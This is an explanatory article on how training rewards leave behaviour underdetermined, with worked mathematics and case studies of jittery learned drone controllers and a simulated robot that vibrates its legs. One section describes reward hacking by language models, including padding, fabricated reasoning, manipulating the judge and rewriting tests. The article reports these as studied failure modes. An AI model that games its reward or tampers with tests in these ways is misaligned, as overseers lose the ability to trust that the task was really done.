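# Degenerate styles in trained AI systems: behaviour that keeps its reward and is still unusable

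## How a reward can leave the style of behaviour undetermined

A degenerate style is a stable way of acting or writing that an AI system learns in training and that makes its output worse to use while lowering its training score little or not at all. Examples include a simulated robot that moves by vibrating its legs and a chatbot that keeps putting goblins into its metaphors, the subject of OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Such styles arise because a training score measures only part of what people want from behaviour, and a system can reach much the same score in many ways that its users would not find equally good.

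### Training by reward

In reinforcement learning, a system tries an action, a reward function scores the outcome, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that turns each situation into an action. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a text. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) describes the aim as maximizing the expected discounted sum of rewards, where discounting makes later rewards count for less. He also argues that once systems leave the laboratory, designers have very little chance of stating their objectives completely and correctly.

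For a walking robot the designer can write the reward as a formula, such as distance covered. Nobody has a formula for a good answer to a question, so chatbot developers train a second network, the reward model, to stand in for one. People, or another AI model, compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. In the usual recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

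1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is the score. A gap of 1 thus corresponds to a judge who picks A about 73% of the time.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions fit the same comparisons between answers, however large the sample. The data may therefore give no way to distinguish a trait that makes answers good from a spurious feature that merely accompanies good answers. They define a feature as spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it, given the prompt and the answer's other features. Length is commonly suspected of being spurious because long answers are often more complete, but among equally complete answers the longer one is no better.

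In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a checker that compares final answers or runs tests. This is safer for some purposes, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that the signal is narrow, because a checker that looks at the final answer ignores the steps that led to it.

Developers commonly use regularizers and demonstrations to shape behaviour that the reward leaves undetermined. A regularizer is an extra term in training that directly penalizes an unwanted property, separately from the task reward. For language models, the usual regularizer is the KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, typically the model before reinforcement learning. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs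 from another. Demonstrations are recorded examples of acceptable behaviour that the system learns to imitate. A chatbot usually trains on demonstrations first, so it already has a writing style when reinforcement learning begins.

### Slack and degenerate style

The slack in a reward is the freedom to choose among policies whose expected reward falls within a small margin of the best achievable. Wang and colleagues describe something close to this when they note that a reward maps many different behaviours to one score, so a flawed evaluator may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same mark. Slack is often harmless, but it becomes a problem when training happens to produce a high-scoring policy that is unpleasant or useless to work with.

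A policy with a degenerate style still earns its reward, so the training curve doesn't reveal the problem to developers, as it would if the policy were failing its task. More training on the same reward puts little or no pressure on the policy to drop the style.

Degenerate styles are harder to separate from reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way that defeats the purpose the reward was meant to serve. Wang and colleagues count padding and ornamental formatting as the mildest level of reward hacking, below fabricated reasoning, manipulation of the judge and tampering with tests. An answer that scores higher because of its padding is an example of both a degenerate style and reward hacking. But a habit that earns no extra reward is not a hack, and calling it one would send developers looking for a loophole that does not exist. A coding system can also hack its reward without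 having any particular style, for example by rewriting the tests it should pass.

A degenerate style can come from three places:

- The reward scores the habit and its alternatives alike, and chance or the workings of the optimizer settle which one the policy adopts.
- The reward scores the habit slightly higher, often through a spurious feature.
- The starting model already had the habit, and training left it there.

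Correcting the reward can remove a habit that the reward encouraged. If the habit had no effect on the reward, developers have to add a regularizer, supply demonstrations or change the starting model. A habit may also have more than one source, since a small reward advantage can reinforce a phrase that the starting model already used occasionally.

### Models that tie on the test

The best evidence that arbitrary choices can determine important behaviour comes from predictive models trained without reinforcement learning. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. A procedure that selects only on that performance chooses among them arbitrarily, even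 if one of them is the model its designers wanted.

The simplest case D'Amour and colleagues give is an epidemic. The standard equations have two unknowns, the rate at which an infected person passes the disease on and the number of days the infection lasts. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, which is the transmission rate minus the reciprocal of the duration. Cases grow at 0.2 per day if the infection lasts one day with a transmission rate of 1.2 per day, or if it lasts ten days with a rate of 0.3. But in the equations, about 1.5% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 30% at the peak of the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, they got forecasts that matched the observed data equally well but had peaks orders of magnitude apart. The initial guess for the duration determined which forecast they got.

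They found the same pattern in real data. They built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic data in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that a predictor can use one in place of another, and each predictor used a different selection. The predictors performed about equally on British test data. On a "non-British" group their performance varied far more, and it was only weakly correlated with their performance on the British data (a rank correlation of 0.135).

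D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which the training data reward the wrong thing. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink because doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous. Any classifier that does well on such data will use the ink, so retraining brings the defect back. An underspecified trait, however, varies when the developer changes only the random seed.

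That contrast suggests a test for habits in trained policies, though the experiments were on predictors and extending them to policies is an inference. A habit that appears in only some repeated runs is probably due to chance, while one that appears in every run more likely comes from the reward or the starting model. How often the habit occurred before training helps to tell those two sources apart.

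Reinforcement learning adds a mechanism of its own. Expected reward is an average weighted by probability, so dividing the probability between two equally good answers scores no better than putting all of it on one. In the simplest setting, with one adjustable number per answer and plain gradient ascent, the logarithm of the ratio between two equally rewarded answers A and B changes at the rate

(p(A) − p(B)) × (R − average reward),

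where p is the policy's current probability and R the reward that both answers earn. While worse answers keep the average below R, whichever of the two is ahead pulls further ahead. A lead that began as luck can become a habit. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise blames the objective itself for the way policies narrow to a few of many comparably good outcomes, where the common explanation had been too little exploration or too weak a regularizer. On its analysis a KL penalty only opposes the narrowing, and developers must tune it with care.

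### What a KL penalty preserves and what it magnifies

How the penalty and the reward balance is a short calculation. Fix a prompt. Write q(y) for the probability that the reference model gives answer y, p(y) for the policy's probability, R(y) for the reward, and β for the strength of the penalty. Training seeks the p that maximizes

Σ p(y) R(y) − β Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)),

with the probabilities summing to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier λ for the summing condition. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(y) to zero gives

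R(y) − β (log(p(y)/q(y)) + 1) + λ = 0,

and rearranging gives

p(y) = q(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, from a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, calls this a "reward-tilted reference": take the reference model, multiply each answer's probability by exp(R/β), and rescale.

Dividing the result for one answer by the result for another removes Z:

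p(B)/p(A) = q(B)/q(A) × exp((R(B) − R(A))/β).

If A and B earn the same reward, the last factor is 1 and the two answers keep their reference proportions. Suppose the reference model gives a correct answer in phrasing A 49.5% of the time, a correct answer in phrasing B 0.5% of the time, and a wrong answer the other 50%. Training that eliminates the wrong answers ends with A at 99% and B at 1%. Both have doubled, so A is still 99 times as likely as B. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) stress in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that weakening the penalty does not change this, since β has dropped out of the ratio. An inherited habit can therefore persist through any amount of training on a reward that does not depend on it.

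Unequal rewards behave very differently, because a difference in reward enters through an exponential. Let phrasing B start at 1% against 99% for A, let B earn 0.5 more, and set β to 0.1. The odds of B against A start at 1 to 99. Training multiplies them by exp(5), about 148, which makes them roughly 1.5 to 1, so B rises to about 60%. The same starting point and the same β give these results for other gaps:

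| Extra reward for B | Factor on B's odds | B's share at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.25 | 12 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 148 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

Whether 0.5 is a slight advantage depends on β. At β = 1, it would raise B only to 1.6%. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant, so two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can still produce different policies.

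The formula also shows how much extra reward it takes to offset an inherited habit. If A is the habit and B the plain alternative, B needs 0.46 more reward than A (β times the logarithm of 99) to become equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues use this relation to raise the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely gives, until they are as likely as the common ones. In their tests on language models and a model for designing molecules, variety increased with no loss of quality. However, variety is a different goal from good style, and a method that spreads probability evenly over every answer above some quality threshold will include any irritating answers that meet it.

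All of this describes the optimum. A real training run uses a finite number of samples and may stop well short of the optimum, so the lucky leads described above can still occur.

### Do omitted variables go to extremes?

Russell (2014) made an earlier and stronger prediction in *Of myths and moonshine*. He warned that a system that optimizes a function of many variables, when its objective depends on only some of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If that held for style in general, every trait missing from the reward would move toward an extreme.

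*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model to prove what happens to attributes that an objective omits. In the model, people want more of every attribute of the world, but the designer's objective includes only some of them. The attributes compete for a limited resource, and each has a minimum level. If optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the objective. That would increase the score, so the system would not yet have reached its optimum.

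An unmentioned attribute can reach its minimum without disaster. A second theorem gives two conditions under which optimization eventually drives people's utility below any given level. The minimum of some unmentioned attribute must be low enough, and, loosely, going far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility ends up falling whichever two of the four the objective includes.

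The argument that optimisation pushes omitted traits to extremes applies only when giving up a trait increases the reward. For example, a robot rewarded for speed may be able to move faster by moving less gently. Many matters of style involve no such trade-off. When a chatbot chooses between two synonyms, dropping one gains nothing that the reward counts, so the starting model or chance decides which it uses. Where there is a trade-off, the reward is not really neutral about the omitted trait, because it indirectly encourages sacrificing it. The resulting habit should be classed with those that the reward favours.

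Other assumptions of the theorems also fail for some habits. People want a moderate amount of length and politeness, not ever more of either. The theorems also assume that optimization continues without limit toward a fixed objective, but a KL penalty limits how far it can go, and developers revise their objectives.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that their result changes when they relax their assumptions. If the system holds every attribute missing from its objective at its starting value, then improving a suitably chosen objective also benefits people. They concede that this is hard to arrange when the set of attributes is large and unknown. The alternative is to keep revising the objective so that it covers whatever matters most at the moment. This guarantees improvement only while the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the pace of revision. People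 must also be able to tell how much each attribute matters, including attributes not yet in the reward.

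## Jittery motor commands in a learned drone controller

A quadrotor's controller adjusts the drone's four propeller motors hundreds of times a second. The pilot's sticks set how fast the drone should rotate about each of its three axes, and the controller chooses motor power to match. Most drones use a PID controller, a classical formula that calculates the correction from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Neuroflight, developed at Boston University, replaces the formula with a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator.

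Neuroflight, a learned drone controller, followed the pilot's commands about as well as a tuned PID controller. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) measured an average tracking error of 5.19 degrees per second for Neuroflight and 5.01 for the PID controller. But Neuroflight's motor commands oscillated rapidly, and it drew 22.87 amps on average, compared with 8.07 for the PID controller. The same team reports in a companion paper, *How to Train your Quadrotor* (2020), that it had to limit its tests because the motors overheated. Neuroflight's developers had trained dozens of networks, and only one was controllable on the real drone.

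Neuroflight's reward discouraged jitter only weakly. Motor commands ranged from 0 to 1, and at each step the reward subtracted 100 times the largest change in any motor's command. It also added up to 1,000 for keeping the tracking error below a threshold with little motor power. A network that met the threshold at 34% power, roughly what this drone needs to hover, earned 660 per step. A jump of a fifth of the full range in one motor's command subtracted only 20. The penalty also depended on the network's previous command, which was not among its inputs.

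### Why commands go to their limits

Control theory explains why learned controllers so often use full power in one direction or the other. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, consider a machine that responds in proportion to a command a, which can take any value from −1 to 1. The designer rewards good states of the machine and may also charge a cost c(a) for the command. Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard result in optimal control, says that the best command at each moment maximizes

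k × a − c(a),

where k is the future reward gained per unit of push in the positive direction. Seyde and colleagues work through three costs. The last two columns here give the best command when k is slightly above and slightly below zero.

| Cost of the command | Best command | k = 0.1 | k = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 if k is positive, −1 if k is negative | 1 | −1 |
| Absolute value of a | 1 if k is above 1, −1 if k is below −1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
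| Square of a | k/2, limited to the range −1 to 1 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

With no penalty, the expression is a straight line in a, so it is highest at one end of the range. Engineers call the result bang-bang control. An absolute-value penalty adds an "off" position between the extremes, and a squared penalty generally produces graded commands. The no-penalty case meets the condition for an omitted trait to go to an extreme, because effort is missing from the reward and more effort increases the reward.

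Extreme commands are not always jittery. A driver who wants to cover a distance and stop in the shortest time accelerates fully and then brakes fully, switching only once. Jitter appears when k keeps changing sign, as it may when a drone is already close to the requested rotation rate. A small change in k then swings a command with no penalty across its whole range, while a command with a squared penalty barely moves. When k stays at exactly zero, the principle does not determine the command, and in continuous time the best bang-bang solution may need infinitely many switches in a finite period.

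Seyde and colleagues removed intermediate commands from learned controllers to find out how much the controllers depend on them. A typical controller draws each command from a bell curve over the whole range. The team replaced this with a weighted coin flip between the minimum and the maximum, then trained controllers with four algorithms on simulated tasks such as walking and balancing a pole. The restricted controllers generally performed as well as the ordinary ones, which also ended up using mostly extreme commands on several tasks. Restricted controllers trained to imitate ordinary ones did well on every task except humanoid walking, so intermediate commands had contributed little to the other tasks.

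The restriction did lower the reward when the task penalized large commands. On one pole-balancing task, the restricted controller swung the pole up and held it there, but kept incurring penalties because it could not issue small commands.

Seyde and colleagues also degraded the sensors and found that both kinds of controller tolerated this about equally well. They suggest that a robot's body acts as a low-pass filter, responding to slow changes in its input and smoothing out fast ones. If a motor command alternates quickly between 1 and −1, a heavy body responds mainly to the average, which is zero. The same reasoning would explain how Neuroflight could track well while its motors overheated, because the drone's frame would average out the oscillation that the motors still had to produce.

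### Noise, control rate and the learning process

Jitter can also appear when it is not optimal, which the theory of optimal commands cannot explain. Mysore and colleagues built a one-dimensional task in which the controller receives its distance from a goal and chooses how far to move. The best move is exactly that distance, and the task has no noise or complicated physics. The learning algorithms nevertheless produced controllers that moved back and forth around the goal in steps of nearly the maximum size. Mysore and colleagues suggest that a controller picks up the oscillation early and training then gets stuck in a local optimum, where every small adjustment makes the score worse.

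The jitter may come partly from the controller's training signal. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward, and then adjust the controller in the direction that raises the estimate. *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (2026) traces jerky control to instability in that direction and smooths the critic instead of the controller. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) suggests that some earlier smoothing methods also worked indirectly, by smoothing the critic's estimate.

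Sensor noise makes the jitter worse. A controller reads the true state plus some error, so its commands change both when the drone moves and when the error fluctuates. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that the steepness of the controller's response multiplies both effects. For example, if a command changes by 50 for each unit of input, a sensor error of 0.01 changes it by 0.5. A bang-bang controller's response is steepest where it switches, so sensor noise affects its commands most there.

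The control rate matters too. Engineers normally run a controller several times faster than the machine can respond, which helps them separate noise from real motion. Mysore and colleagues found that networks running much faster than the machine seemed more likely to learn jerky behaviour. The network in *How to Train your Quadrotor* issued about 730 commands a second, so its commands could alternate at up to 365 cycles per second. Neuroflight's motor signals had their high-frequency peak at about 330 cycles per second. If its network ran at a similar rate, its commands were reversing direction at almost every step.

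### The CAPS penalties and the smoothness score

Mysore and colleagues' remedy is a regularizer called CAPS, short for Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness. (Designers of walking robots can also teach style from recorded motion.) If J is the ordinary training objective, CAPS maximizes

J − λ_T L_T − λ_S L_S,

where the two λ values set the strength of the penalties. The temporal penalty L_T is the distance between the command in one state and the command in the next. The spatial penalty L_S is the distance between the command in a state and the command in a slightly altered copy of it, which the algorithm makes by adding random noise. The temporal term discourages sudden changes during flight, and the spatial term discourages strong reactions to small measurement errors.

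If a single motor command runs +1, −1, +1, −1, each of its three changes has size 2, so the temporal penalty averages 2. The penalty for the sequence 0, 0, 0, 0 is 0. Both sequences average 0, and a slow-moving body would respond to them in much the same way, so a reward that measured only the body's motion might score them almost equally. With λ_T set to 0.1, the weighted penalty in CAPS would average 0.2 per step for the first sequence and 0 for the second.

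The team also needed a way to measure jitter. Earlier work had looked for tall peaks in the frequency spectrum, which shows how much of a signal oscillates at each rate. But neural networks sometimes spread their jitter over many frequencies, with no clear peak. Mysore and colleagues therefore defined a smoothness score,

Sm = 2/(n × f_s) × Σ M_i f_i,

where M_i is the strength of the oscillation at frequency f_i, n is the number of frequencies and f_s is the number of samples per second. A constant command scores 0. A tremor contributes twice as much as another of equal strength at half the frequency. Lower scores mean smoother control, but scores from different tasks are not necessarily comparable.

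### What smoothness cost in flight

Mysore and colleagues trained ten CAPS controllers from different random starting points and flew them on the drone. They also flew controllers trained with only one of the two penalties.

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Smoothness score × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
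| Temporal penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Spatial penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| CAPS | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

CAPS made control smoother but less accurate. It used 79% less current than Neuroflight, but its tracking error was 79% higher. The team considered an error below 10 degrees per second acceptable for real flight, and all the CAPS controllers were safe to fly.

The comparison with Neuroflight doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties. The CAPS controllers also trained on a much simpler reward, covering tracking error and a minimum level of thrust. The Neuroflight figures come from a single controller, the best its developers had, while the CAPS figures are averages over ten controllers.

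Sources differ somewhat on where Neuroflight's jitter began. *How to Train your Quadrotor* describes its control as smooth in simulation and attributes the oscillation to differences between the simulator and the real drone. But in the CAPS measurements, Neuroflight's smoothness score (higher is less smooth) was already 3.23 in simulation, about 11 times the PID controller's 0.29 and roughly the same ratio as in flight. The move to hardware made the jitter somewhat worse, but most of it was probably there already. The simulation results did not include electrical current, so they could not show how much extra current the jitter would draw.

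The companion paper shows that a smooth controller can also be accurate. Its training method, RE+AL, produced controllers with an average error of 4.20 degrees per second and a current of 5.86 amps, both lower than the PID controller's. RE+AL still penalizes changes in motor commands through the reward, but it combines the parts of the reward differently. Neuroflight added the parts together, so a high score on one could make up for a low score on another. RE+AL gives each part a score between 0 and 1 and takes the geometric mean, which for three scores is the cube root of their product. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. A controller therefore gains less from accurate tracking when its motor commands are jittery.

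RE+AL also adds the previous motor command to the network's inputs and trains on continuously changing targets that resemble a pilot's stick movements. The flight tests did not isolate the effect of each of these changes, so they do not show which mattered most. In preliminary tests, longer training made the motor commands noisier on the real drone, even though performance in simulation continued to improve.

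### Why filters and reward penalties can fail

Filtering the network's output instead of changing the network, for example by averaging the last few commands, can make control worse. Filters work well with classical controllers, but a learned controller trained on a machine without the filter, and the filter changes how the machine responds. When the response is slower than in training, the network may issue a larger correction and overshoot. On the one-dimensional task, Mysore and colleagues found that two common filters caused slight overshoot and oscillation, while a third led to complete loss of control.

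Including the filter during training creates a different problem. A filtered command depends on earlier commands, which violates an assumption of reinforcement learning that the current state contains everything that determines what happens next. Adding the history to the network's inputs fixes this but makes the task harder to learn. The team had some success with that approach on simple tasks but none on the drone.

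Penalizing jitter through the reward has its own risks. A reward penalty affects the controller only through estimates of future reward, whereas CAPS penalizes the network's output directly. In *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021) tried a reward penalty of 0.05 for every change of action in two simulated driving tasks. The penalty reduced oscillation when overtaking on a two-way road, but it was counterproductive at an intersection, where rewards were sparse (most steps earned nothing). Ahn and colleagues cite this result among several reports that reward penalties can increase oscillation when rewards are sparse.

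Chen and colleagues conjecture that the penalty interfered with the original reward and left the controllers in a poor local optimum. Seyde and colleagues saw a related failure when they penalized large commands in sparse-reward tasks. Ordinary controllers reduced the penalty by doing very little, so they never discovered the reward. Controllers limited to extreme commands could not do this, and they solved the tasks.

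Chen and colleagues propose an alternative that leaves the reward unchanged. A second learned component decides how likely the controller is to repeat its last action instead of choosing a new one. In their driving tasks and Atari games, this reduced oscillation with almost no loss of performance. They also explain that the problem had received so little attention because researchers usually judged controllers only by total reward.

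### Penalizing zigzags and limiting sensitivity

The CAPS temporal penalty applies to every change in the motor commands, including useful ones. A drone must change its commands to start a fast turn, and a strong penalty makes it respond sluggishly. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with Grad-CAPS, which penalizes differences between successive changes. The steady sequence 0, 1, 2, 3 changes by 1 each time, so its basic Grad-CAPS penalty is 0, while its CAPS penalty is 1 per step. The zigzag +1, −1, +1, −1 changes by −2, +2 and −2, so successive changes differ by 4. Grad-CAPS also scales the penalty up when the commands make little net progress, so it penalizes small zigzags as well as large ones.

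In a test of following a cosine wave, where rewards closer to zero are better, an unregularized controller scored −16.6, CAPS −20.7 and Grad-CAPS −14.2. CAPS had the smallest changes between commands but followed the wave worst, so it lost accuracy for smoothness as it did on the drone. Every controller in this test had the same reward function.

Other methods limit how strongly a controller can react to any change in its input. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in input that caused it. *TACO* (2025), a controller for acrobatic drones, caps this constant in every layer of its network. The limits multiply across layers, so three layers with a limit of 2 each can amplify a change at most eightfold, not counting any scaling of inputs and outputs. LipsNet builds a similar limit into the controller's calculations, and its successor LipsNet++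 adds a filter and penalizes sensitivity during training. These limits protect against noise from any direction, but they can also suppress reactions that the task requires.

Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, object that CAPS alters states with random noise, which can produce states the machine would never reach. Their method, ASAP, uses only states from real transitions. It trains a predictor to estimate the next command from the preceding state, pulls the actual command toward that prediction, and adds the Grad-CAPS penalty. On a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target, ASAP lowered the smoothness score by 31% and cut the average distance from the target from 0.90 to 0.62 centimetres. Precision improved because the arm had to hold still once it arrived.

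### CATS and late smoothing

Ahn and colleagues' method, CATS, drops the spatial penalty and uses only a temporal one. The strength of this penalty increases linearly from zero to λ over training, so the controller can first learn to do the task and then learn to do it smoothly.

Researchers had generally assumed that a temporal penalty could not protect against sensor noise, because it compares only states that follow one another. Ahn and colleagues prove that it has a spatial effect as well. Let L_T be the average squared difference between the command in one state and the command in the next. Now pick a next state, draw two states independently from those that lead to it, and let L_S be the average squared difference between their commands. Then

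L_S ≤ 2 L_T.

To prove the bound, suppose the command in one next state is b, and the commands in the states that lead to it have mean m and variance V. Their average squared distance from b is V + (m − b)², which is the next state's contribution to L_T. The average squared difference between two independent draws from them is 2V, which is the next state's contribution to L_S. Since (m − b)² cannot be negative, 2V is at most twice the contribution to L_T, and averaging over all next states gives L_S ≤ 2L_T. For example, if the earlier commands are 0.4 and 0.6 with equal probability and b is 0.5, then L_T is 0.01 and L_S is 0.02, exactly twice as large.

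The bound covers only pairs of states that lead to the same next state, so it may not cover every pair of similar states. Ahn and colleagues assume that similar states often have next states in common, and they tested what follows from this by adding noise to the controllers' inputs. The noise affected CATS about as little as it affected several methods with an explicit spatial penalty, except in one combination of task and algorithm.

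They also compared return (the total reward in an episode) and smoothness on standard simulated tasks. Ant is a four-legged robot and Walker is a two-legged one. PPO and SAC are two widely used learning algorithms. Each cell gives the return (higher is better), followed by the smoothness score (lower is better).

| Method | Ant, PPO | Ant, SAC | Walker, PPO | Walker, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 1,411 / 1.464 | 3,656 / 2.286 | 3,510 / 1.682 | 4,189 / 1.268 |
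| CAPS | 1,873 / 1.222 | 3,482 / 2.264 | 3,626 / 0.505 | 4,651 / 1.178 |
| Grad-CAPS | 2,354 / 1.180 | 3,609 / 1.940 | 3,384 / 0.626 | 4,381 / 0.905 |
| ASAP | 2,807 / 1.111 | 3,588 / 1.383 | 3,754 / 0.490 | 4,466 / 0.795 |
| LipsNet++ | 2,297 / 0.266 | 4,283 / 2.264 | 2,344 / 0.993 | 4,419 / 1.093 |
| CATS | 2,973 / 0.127 | 4,251 / 0.557 | 4,071 / 0.407 | 4,714 / 0.419 |

CATS was the smoothest method in all four columns, and its average return was never below that of the unsmoothed controller. The gains in return are less certain than the gains in smoothness. On Walker with PPO, the 95% confidence intervals for CATS and the unsmoothed controller overlap, each extending about 600 either way. The comparison may also favour CATS somewhat, because Ahn and colleagues tuned CATS and LipsNet++ for these experiments but took the settings for the other methods from the earlier ASAP study.

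Part of the result comes from increasing the penalty gradually. On Ant with SAC, a penalty fixed at its final strength from the beginning gave a return of 2,572, and one fixed at half that strength gave 3,129. The unsmoothed controller reached 3,656 and CATS reached 4,251. CATS had a higher return than both fixed versions in five of the six combinations of task and algorithm. Strong smoothing early in training appears to stop the controller from trying the abrupt movements that would have led it to a better way of walking.

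Finally, Ahn and colleagues tested a real robot arm that had to hold its tip near a target for one second. The unsmoothed controller stayed within 10 centimetres on every attempt in simulation, but on only 3 of 36 targets in reality, because its oscillations grew on the physical arm. CAPS succeeded on 18 and CATS on 26. Jitter mattered less in a second task, where the arm only had to put down a cube without holding its position afterwards. The unsmoothed controller succeeded in 4 of 10 trials, CATS in 5 and CAPS in 6.

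## Vibrating robot legs and spinning game players

Legged robots can also learn to vibrate, which can be enough to move them along in a simulator. Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to follow speed and turning commands. The speed part of the reward was proportional to exp(−e), where e is the gap between the commanded and actual velocity in metres per second. A gap of 0.1 reduced this part by about 10%. The reward had a similar term for turning rate, but none for how the legs moved or how hard the feet struck the ground.

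The robot learned to move by vibrating its legs at high speed and with large torques. At target speeds of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 metres per second, it averaged 0.42, 0.82, 1.22 and 1.61. Escontrela and colleagues explain that the gait exploited inaccuracies in the simulated physics. They never tried it on the real robot because the violent motion risked damaging it.

Engineers compare the efficiency of walking machines by their cost of transport, which is mechanical power divided by the product of weight and speed. The vibrating robot's cost of transport was 14.03 at the lowest speed and 5.18 at the highest. Its power per unit of weight, which is the cost of transport multiplied by speed, rose by only about 40% while its speed nearly quadrupled. Most of the power apparently went into shaking that the robot did at any speed, so the lower cost of transport doesn't mean the gait became calmer.

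### Thirteen hand-written terms

The usual fix is to add more reward terms. Escontrela and colleagues tested a set of 13 style terms that other researchers had developed for training legged robots. One term rewards long steps, and the other 12 penalise bouncing, rocking, tilting, falling, collisions, hard footfalls, torque, joint acceleration, abrupt changes in the motor commands, and breaches of the joint and torque limits. Each term has its own weight, from 10 for exceeding a joint limit down to 0.00000025 for joint acceleration. Part of that range reflects different units, but somebody still has to find weights that work together, and a new robot or task may need new ones.

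Designers added most of these terms after a robot trained on an incomplete reward did something they disliked, so the list may not cover faults they haven't seen yet.

### A style reward learned from a dog

The alternative came from computer animation. In *AMP*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) wanted simulated characters to move naturally, but nobody had a good formula for naturalness. Animators had tried rewarding symmetry, stability and low effort, but this helps with only some movements. Adversarial motion priors, the method in *AMP*, instead defines a style by examples. It trains a second network to distinguish recorded motion from the character's own, and rewards the character for motion that the network classifies as recorded.

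Escontrela and colleagues applied this to their robot using 4.5 seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning in place. They first converted the dog's movements into joint angles for the robot, a step called retargeting.

The second network is called the discriminator. Its input is a transition, meaning the robot's state at one moment and at the next, and its output is a number D. Training pushes D toward 1 for transitions from the dog and toward −1 for transitions from the robot, by minimizing

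average of (D − 1)² over dog transitions + average of (D + 1)² over robot transitions + gradient penalty.

The gradient penalty discourages D from changing steeply around the dog's transitions, which makes training steadier. Leaving it aside, the best value of D is easy to find. If a transition has frequency d in the dog data and p in the robot's motion, it contributes d(D − 1)² + p(D + 1)² to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

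D = (d − p)/(d + p).

The style reward for the transition is then

max(0, 1 − 0.25 (D − 1)²).

| Where the transition occurs | D | Style reward |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the dog data | 1 | 1 |
| Three times as often in the dog data | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| Equally often in both | 0 | 0.75 |
| Three times as often in the robot's motion | −0.5 | 0.44 |
| Only in the robot's motion | −1 | 0 |

A dog doesn't move by vibrating its feet, so a well-trained discriminator gives that gait a style reward near zero. The robot and the discriminator train together, and as the robot's motion becomes more like the dog's, the discriminator has to detect subtler differences.

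The total reward was 0.35 times the task reward plus 0.65 times the style reward. Suppose, for simplicity, that the task reward also has a maximum of 1. A vibrating gait with a task reward of 0.98 and no style reward gets a total of 0.34. A gait that matches the dog's but is less accurate, with a task reward of 0.94 and a style reward of 0.75, gets 0.82, so the style reward more than makes up for the lost accuracy.

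### What each reward produced

Each cell below gives the robot's average speed in metres per second, followed by its cost of transport.

| Commanded speed | Task reward only | 13 hand-written terms | Learned style reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.42 / 14.03 | 0.41 / 1.54 | 0.36 / 1.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 / 8.00 | 0.88 / 1.37 | 0.77 / 0.93 |
| 1.2 | 1.22 / 6.05 | 1.28 / 1.40 | 1.11 / 1.02 |
| 1.6 | 1.61 / 5.18 | 1.67 / 1.41 | 1.52 / 1.12 |

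Both fixes removed the vibration but made the robot less accurate. It was always a little slow with the learned style reward and always a little fast with the hand-written terms, by an average of 0.06 metres per second in each case. The vibrating robot was off by less than 0.02. Under the speed reward formula, an error of 0.06 loses about 6% of the reward and an error of 0.02 about 2%, so vibrating probably earned slightly more than walking properly. The vibrating gait was therefore not an arbitrary choice among equally rewarded ones, because the reward ignored effort and using more effort made the robot slightly more accurate.

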